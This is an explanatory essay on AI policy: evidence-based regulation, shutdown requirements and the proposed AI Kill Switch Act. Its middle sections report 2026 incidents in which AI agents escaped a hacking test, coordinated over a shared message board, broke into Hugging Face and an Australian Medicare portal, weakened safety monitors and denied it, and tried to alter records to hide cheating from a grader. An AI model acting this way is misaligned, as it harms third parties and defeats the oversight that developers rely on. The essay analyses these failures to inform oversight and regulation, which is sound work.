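Newsom's call for a bill based on "empirical evidence and science" is part of a wider dispute over whether AI regulation should wait for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote the main proponents of waiting and try to answer them. The case for waiting combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

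In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence to justify "highly committal policy". That seems right, and it implies that a cheap rule needs less evidence than an expensive one. Suppose a shutdown capability costs a developer $2 million a year and has an even chance of stopping a $1 billion disaster. It is worth having if the chance of such a disaster is above 0.4% a year. An equally effective rule that cost $100 million a year would be worth having only if that chance were above 20%.

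Nobody knows the real probability, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimating the risk from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate a forecast. Lofgren's letter made the related point that nobody had observed the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. This was true, but a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a shuttle would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time. Many safe machines also have clean records, so the example shows only that a clean record doesn't settle whether a technology is safe.

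Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should first establish how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This test is sensible for some harms. Restricting a model achieves little if a search engine already gives people the same dangerous instructions, and SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was otherwise reasonably accessible. The test is less useful for agents that act by themselves, because they can do things a search engine does not, such as breaking into a computer or deleting a database.

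The case for waiting is weakest in assuming that good evidence will reach the government in time, because developers hold most of it and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and according to Casper and colleagues the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's written note about a danger can help the other side win a lawsuit, so the evidence a government is waiting for may never be written down.

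Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They set a passage from Lofgren's letter beside the testimony of a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a bit unfair, because there was already strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes cancer, whereas the evidence in 2024 for catastrophic harm from AI was mostly argument and early experiments. People can abuse the demand for evidence, but that doesn't make the demand wrong in a particular case.

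Events after the veto gave both sides some support. In April 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that one of its models had reached an early warning level for assisting serious cyberattacks. New evidence had therefore arrived within about seven months, as those who wanted to wait might have hoped, but it came from the companies, which had no legal duty in California to publish it.

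Legislators were still cautious about how to describe the risks of advanced AI. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 cited "growing evidence" that it could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted version refers only to "concern".

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures a government takes early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. But if it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

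Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them document risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence. One objection is that the information may later lead to lawsuits or heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is meant to persuade people, and that the information would have these effects only if it persuaded them.

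The California Report reached a similar position by using a broader definition of evidence than Lofgren's letter had. It counts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as well as observed harm, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both this report and the 2024 article calling for a high standard of evidence, so the two positions are closer than the dispute over SB 1047 suggested.

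A shutdown requirement doesn't fit neatly into either kind of rule. It resembles a process rule because it doesn't restrict how a model is used, but it makes developers build something as well as write a document. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document whether they have shutdown procedures and what these are. The case for requiring the capability itself is that a developer running a model on its own servers can probably build it fairly cheaply. SB 1047 would have required much more foresight in its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the call for evidence was more persuasive against that part of the bill.

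SB 53 follows the process approach only in part. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn from them, and it leaves out the audits that would have checked what companies publish about themselves. It also omits the shutdown disclosure, one of the least burdensome items on Casper and colleagues' list. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to disclose whether they can shut down their models.

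## What AI agents did in 2026 and how much of it had been foreseen

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a model's developer to be able to shut down every copy it controlled. In July 2026 OpenAI had to do roughly that. Within about a day of an alert on July 19, it stopped the test in which its agents had misbehaved. Shutting down the whole family of models took until July 23, and the company shut down one more version that it had missed on July 29, more than two weeks after the agents broke into another company's systems.

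That company was Hugging Face, and the break-in was the most serious of the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and October. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

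The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents got past the environment's limits, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, did the rest.

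In its technical report, OpenAI dates the main break-in to July 11–13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents also used other people's accounts on four more services.

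Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert two days later was about a separate problem, agents tampering with OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators connected the agents to the break-in on July 20, when they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

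### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour back to May. On May 8 an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

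By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and closed the gaps they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

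The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed signals, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

Knight Capital's staff generally did not read their early warnings, whereas OpenAI's staff read the June alert, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue. The July repair resembles Knight's narrow fix after its near miss in 2011.

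The report also gives good evidence about the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has solved. Those 198, some of which may be impossible, make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. They appeared interested in Hugging Face only for the answers it might hold, and OpenAI describes the behaviour as cheating on a test.

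### The Medicare portal

The second major disclosure involved a much more ordinary task, research on medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent doing this research tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official correspondence to reconstruct what followed.

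The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a search of records from billions of agent runs. The company waited until September 10 to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it. The public learned of the incident on September 24, when the government announced that the agent had obtained non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

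Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Four days after the announcement, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents.

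Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The breach also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. If parliament passes the law before an AI agent causes a major failure, the law will be anticipatory, although a near miss helped bring it about.

A stop mechanism would not have addressed any of the causes of the delays. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know there was anything to report. It then took 29 days to send an email, and the Australian government took nine more to pass the news to the people who needed it. A legal reporting deadline might have made OpenAI send the email sooner, but only better monitoring could have shortened the initial 54-day delay.

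### False tips and weakened monitors

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

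Eleven days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but told ABC News that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases did little direct harm, but they matter because every other safeguard depends on somebody noticing a problem.

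OpenAI reported that models involved in the Hugging Face breach sometimes tried to alter their own message records to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors relied on, and it found little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

The intervals below run from the start of each intrusion or action:

| Incident | Harm | Developer noticed | Developer told the victim | Public learned who was responsible |
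|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11 | Private code, passwords and some internal data taken | 8 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | Non-public files read | Up to 54 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| Police tip site, July | One false tip, marked as spam | Within about two months | About two months | By October 9 |

The 8-day interval for Hugging Face was the shortest, but it may make OpenAI look faster than it was, because the agents had been back on the internet since July 8. It also helped that Hugging Face had noticed first and published what it knew. Where the victim noticed nothing, as in Australia, the interval was much longer.

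### What people had foreseen

Researchers had foreseen this general type of failure before 2026. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, listed abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, including hacking and carrying out long plans unsupervised. It also recorded broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, and that models were increasingly finding loopholes in tests. It still judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control.

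The Hugging Face breach five months later doesn't strictly refute that judgement, because the reports were discussing scenarios in which people have no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI regained it. But neither edition gave readers much reason to expect that agents taking a developer's own safety test would break into another company that summer.

Stix and colleagues gave more practical advice in their November 2025 report for Apollo Research. They argued that developers cannot yet reliably tell whether a model will misbehave, but can control where it works, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. These controls were weak in OpenAI's test environment, where many separate test runs relied on one shared service and one shared password, so agents that should have been isolated could cooperate. Nuclear engineers would recognise this danger, in which a single weakness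 undermines several safeguards at once.

The most specific warnings came from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's September 2024 card for o1-preview described a hacking test that was impossible because the target computer had failed to start. The model explored the network, got into the system that was running the test and took the answer. That is very close to what happened at Hugging Face, except that o1-preview stayed within OpenAI's own test setup. In April 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview described an early version that broke out of a restricted computer and reached the internet after a tester asked it to try. It then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

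The weakened monitors had a precedent too. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 model, instructed to pursue a goal above all else, tried to disable what it took to be its monitoring in about 5% of trials and usually denied this when questioned. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's agents had only routine instructions. The tests had correctly shown that models could try to disable monitoring, but their artificial setup made them a poor guide to when this would happen.

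Cooperation between agents was less clearly foreseen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) had warned that groups of agents might collude or acquire abilities that no single agent has. But OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation, and its staff did not grasp the importance of the message board when they first saw it. The Medicare breach was also surprising, because warnings about hacking mostly concerned models that people had told to hack or given very strong goals, whereas this agent was looking up health spending.

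OpenAI had planned for some of these risks. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered the risk that models used inside the company would get around oversight. In July, an OpenAI post about long-running models described a model in internal use that had explored other computers "without a good reason to do so".

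OpenAI had foreseen this type of failure, but nobody seems to have predicted where, when or how it would happen. Somebody reading OpenAI's records could have guessed the likely target and the method two months ahead. On May 13 an agent with permitted web access, searching for a missing file, had gone to Hugging Face and used somebody else's exposed password there. Other agents did something similar on May 26. OpenAI had automated systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated them on coding agents and a few kinds of training it considered the riskiest, and did not apply them to all tests.

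A regulator could have known by late 2024 that a model given an impossible task may go outside its test environment to solve it, although it could not have foreseen the notes on the shared service. That knowledge would have been enough to require isolation, monitoring and a way to stop a test, but not to specify which internal service to secure. The SEC was in a similar position in 2010, when it required brokers to block runaway orders without knowing which program would produce them.

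### What the companies changed

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. OpenAI made more extensive changes. Immediately after the breach, it paused research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with possible internet access. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, which Time covered (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

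A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the barriers continually. The need for a second pause suggests that the first round of repairs was incomplete.

The new monitoring system examines what models do and, where possible, the reasoning they write down. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

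OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, there was time to act, because the two half-hours would have taken up only one hour of that time.

The claim is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own analysis, done when the company already knew how the incident had turned out. It is easier to build a monitor for a known failure than for one that hasn't happened yet. The claim also covers only what the system would have caught, not how many false alarms it would have raised. People can learn to dismiss alarms when many of them are false.

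OpenAI received an alert on June 27, before the breach, but the staff on call let the test continue. The new rule on pausing may therefore be a bigger improvement than the new monitor. It requires staff to pause the work unless they can show that an alert is false, whereas in June somebody had to decide that the activity was bad enough to stop. The June responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause.

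In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, one reason for building it was an alert that had not led to the expected stop. OpenAI controls this kill switch, which can stop a single job or many. The models also stop if Control Room itself breaks down.

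Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it is measured from the decision to halt. If an alert and its review each take the full half-hour, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total delay. A delay of an hour would have been short enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which took days to develop, but too long to prevent the failures at Knight or PocketOS. Another limitation is that Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, whereas customers' agents run elsewhere.

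Control Room would probably have helped with the clean-up in July, when OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved. A central list of running models should make that much faster. OpenAI built Control Room after a near miss, although no law specifically required it.

The company has also begun to argue for binding rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any major training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face breach in urging governments to enact industry-wide security requirements.

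### Near misses or major failures

These incidents were all near misses by the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million. None of the companies' accounts mentions a death or an injury, and the reported damage is mainly stolen code and passwords, files that an agent should not have read, and cleanup work.

Whether the financial threshold was met is a little less certain than it looks. OpenAI says that securing its research systems came at "great cost", and several weeks of delayed training at a company of its size could conceivably be worth more than $100 million. But OpenAI chose to bear that cost as a preventive measure. If it counted as damage, a small accident could be classed as a disaster because the company responded cautiously.

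The term "near miss" can also make the Hugging Face breach sound milder than it was. Agents gained administrator-level control over part of another company's live systems. They used it to seek the answers to a test, but with a different goal they could have used the same access to delete data or alter software that many other companies download.

The breach also looks more serious on Stix and colleagues' second scale, which measures how hard an event is to interrupt. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but it did not know it needed to until eight days after the main break-in began. Citigroup was in the same position for about ten minutes in 2022.

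The incidents are probably better evidence about developers' monitoring than about how dangerous agents are in general. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the hacking test, and it later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software that customers get. That result is encouraging for its customers. It is less relevant to the Medicare agent, which also lacked the usual safeguards but was not taking a hacking test, and to future models that companies will first run internally with fewer protections. The European inquiries have not yet settled whether the EU's exemption for research and testing covers those internal runs.

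## Government powers to shut down AI: proposals in Washington and London

OpenAI built Control Room to halt its own models. A month before the Hugging Face breach, the US government took Anthropic's models offline using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

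The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off every customer. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Fable 5 had been offline worldwide for eighteen days.

### A power without a standard

The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, concludes that it most likely relied on export regulations, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Under those regulations, the department can impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter, without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls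 to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

The law probably does not cover this much. A model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. Some of the model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might also count. But the letter apparently covered all use by foreigners, and export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic did not go to court, so no judge has ruled on this.

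The two sides also disagreed about the facts. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted because another company claimed to have bypassed the models' safeguards, and that officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The other company was reportedly Amazon. Its researchers' method let Fable 5 find security flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a usable "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

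Whoever was right, nobody had told Anthropic beforehand how good its safeguards had to be, and the letter gave no details of the danger. Earlier that month the administration had issued an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, which deliberately avoided licensing. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make its safeguards perfect, so applying the same test to everyone would halt new releases. That is probably an exaggeration, since officials could distinguish minor weaknesses from grave ones, though they would need written criteria for doing so.

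Favouritism is also hard to rule out without a written standard. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was challenging that decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves a political motive, and Amazon, as a major investor in Anthropic, had little reason to invent a problem. A published standard would have protected the government too, because officials could have cited it to justify the order.

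The shutdown also harmed the defenders of computer systems, whom it was meant to help, and angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations. The law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That seems right, since Americans lost access too, but the motive made little difference to a European company that had built its work around Fable 5. By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US kill switch, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

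The episode ended as informally as it began. On June 26 the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. When it lifted the remaining controls four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

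Still, the order was a fairly encouraging test of the mechanism. It showed that a company can withdraw a model from all its customers within hours, at least when it runs the model on servers it controls. But it left open whether a company could stop agents already working inside its own research systems, which was OpenAI's problem a month later.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Lieu (2026) complained in *AI is already too powerful* that the June order left "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". The bill would require companies to build a range of controls and let the Department of Homeland Security order their use.

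The posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the AI system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices, the same figure as in California's SB 1047. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can also qualify if it earns that much.

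Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would be exempt however powerful its models were. But the department could correct a bad threshold without waiting for Congress. It would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and consider which companies could advance AI's abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

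Also within 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain four abilities:

- to stop a model from running
- to end users' access to it
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- to shut the system down altogether

The department would also have to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. But it could decide not to require them, so the graduated response that the sponsors advertise is partly optional.

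The draft does not specify how fast any of this must happen, so even OpenAI, which needed ten days to shut down all the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, could have argued that it had the required ability. The department could add a time limit in its rules. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these would not be due until 180 days after enactment, 90 days after the rules.

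The draft also does not require a company to show, before an emergency, that its controls work. The department could investigate and demand documents at any time, but it would have to carry out a check only after it had ordered a shutdown and the company had reported complying. Knight Capital believed that its controls met the SEC's rule until they failed. A yearly exercise in which an inspector timed the company stopping a running agent would have been easy to add.

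### Attackers, and copies running elsewhere

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory off switch is a deliberate weakness. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993, with a built-in way for the government to read people's messages. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The article concedes that a kill switch would threaten the availability of AI systems, whereas the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, but predicts that attackers would still target the switch.

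The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks because the chip gave the government a new way to decrypt communications, while under the draft an official would order a shutdown and the company would carry it out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June, so requiring it to keep that ability would add little that an attacker could exploit.

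The worry is more reasonable about a single control that stops everything at once, because someone who broke into it, or a misbehaving agent that had gained administrator access, could cut off every customer. The company can make this harder by keeping the control on separate systems and requiring two people to approve a full shutdown. Narrower controls also help, since an attacker who captured the control for one agent would gain very little. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need (Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026)).

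Downloaded copies of a model pose a harder problem, because no company can switch off copies that other people hold. Unlike SB 1047, the federal draft does not exempt such copies, so a company that publishes its models' weights might face a duty it could not perform. Alternatively, the bill might not cover that company at all. The draft applies to companies that provide access through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it is unclear whether a download counts. The department would probably settle the question when it revised the definitions, since it would have to consider how weights are made available.

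Lieu seems mainly concerned with models whose weights companies keep private. In August he justified the bill by pointing to unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. A shutdown order would not stop those models, and it might push some customers towards them.

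One way to reach such copies is through the chips they run on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. The objection about attackers applies fully here, because anyone who took over the licensing system could disable many computers, including ones unrelated to the emergency. The proposal also wouldn't affect chips that people already own. A duty that covers only hosted models seems better for now, as long as nobody mistakes it for control over all AI.

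### When the government could order a shutdown

The duty to build the controls would apply before anything had gone wrong, but an order to use them would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds of incident: a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it conceals what it can do or is doing from the people monitoring it; it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; or, in a "loss-of-control scenario", it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

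Of the four types of incident, only the one defined by deaths and damage requires harm to have occurred. The department could act on the other three after a near miss, which makes the draft more useful for prevention than its best-known threshold suggests. A company would have to report any of the four within 15 days of learning about it.

But the department could not act on danger alone. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes a supporter, Brad Carson, who believes the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft, however, mentions credible risk only in describing the controls that companies might have to build. If researchers found that a model on sale would help anyone disable a power grid, but nobody had yet tried, there would be no covered incident.

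For the same reason, the bill probably would not have authorised the June order. Its sponsors cite that episode as one of two problems the bill addresses, but the government was concerned that people could misuse Fable 5, and the evidence was a demonstration by researchers. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter. To replace improvised shutdowns with a proper procedure, Congress would have to cover dangerous models that have not yet misbehaved and limit the use of export law where the new procedure applies.

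In another respect, the draft is too broad. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault and the agent deletes the test that revealed it, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the draft would require a report to the department and let the Secretary order a response. That response must be "proportionate", so shutting down the whole model over a deleted test would be unlawful, but companies could still overwhelm the department with trivial reports.

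Such a loose definition also leaves room for political abuse. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who serve the same president. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

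That is a clear improvement on June, when Anthropic had no set procedure and waited eighteen days. Under the bill it would have had an answer within a week. But the draft sets no expiry date for an order. The department must report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for that either. The bill could instead make orders lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended them. The government could then act at once in an emergency but would have to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

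Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay suggesting a different safeguard. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An outside finding would be especially useful for a model that had not yet caused an incident, because the case for blocking it would rest entirely on technical judgement.

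Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Lieu and Moran's draft answers the first two questions reasonably well but is much weaker on when a switch would be used.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's covered revenue for a company with $500 million of it. The draft forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That is sensible for paperwork but would be less so for a stop control that turned out not to work, and the department would have to decide whether such a failure was a "technical defect".

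Shutting down a widely used model could also do serious damage. A hospital might use it to process test results, or an electricity company to manage repairs. The draft would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but does not expressly require it to do so when issuing an order. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) advises businesses to find out now which tasks they could move to another supplier, an earlier model or a process without AI. Companies need such plans anyway, because a supplier can go offline for many reasons. The government would also have less reason to hesitate over an order if the most important users could manage without the model for a few days.

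### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The sponsors' other example was the Hugging Face breach, although it cannot have inspired the original draft. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the posted text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The agents were still breaking in that day. The drafters had evidently foreseen the general problem, but it is doubtful that their text would have covered this case.

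An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and the bill may not cover such models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The draft partly supports this interpretation, since it defines a covered company as one that makes "such technology" available to third parties and earns revenue from it. On that reading, OpenAI would have duties for the models it sells but not for one it uses only in its own research.

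The broader reading seems better because the draft defines covered technology by the cost of computing alone. The requirement to offer something for sale appears only in the definition of a covered company. OpenAI would be covered because of its existing products, and would then need to be able to stop any of its models whose computing had cost enough.

The narrow reading would also exempt the newest models, which Lieu and Moran are unlikely to have intended. If each model had to meet the revenue test by itself, no model could qualify in the calendar year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercially available model involved in the attack, would have been exempt. OpenAI's flagship was still GPT-5.5 in mid-June, so the newer model almost certainly earned less than $500 million in 2025.

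The more serious obstacle is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out, so TechRepublic concludes that the breach may not qualify. CyberScoop's article makes the same point in arguing that the bill should be rejected.

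There are two arguments for covering the attack anyway. First, the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. Second, Hugging Face was never part of the test, so one could say that the attack was outside the testing even though it happened while the test was running.

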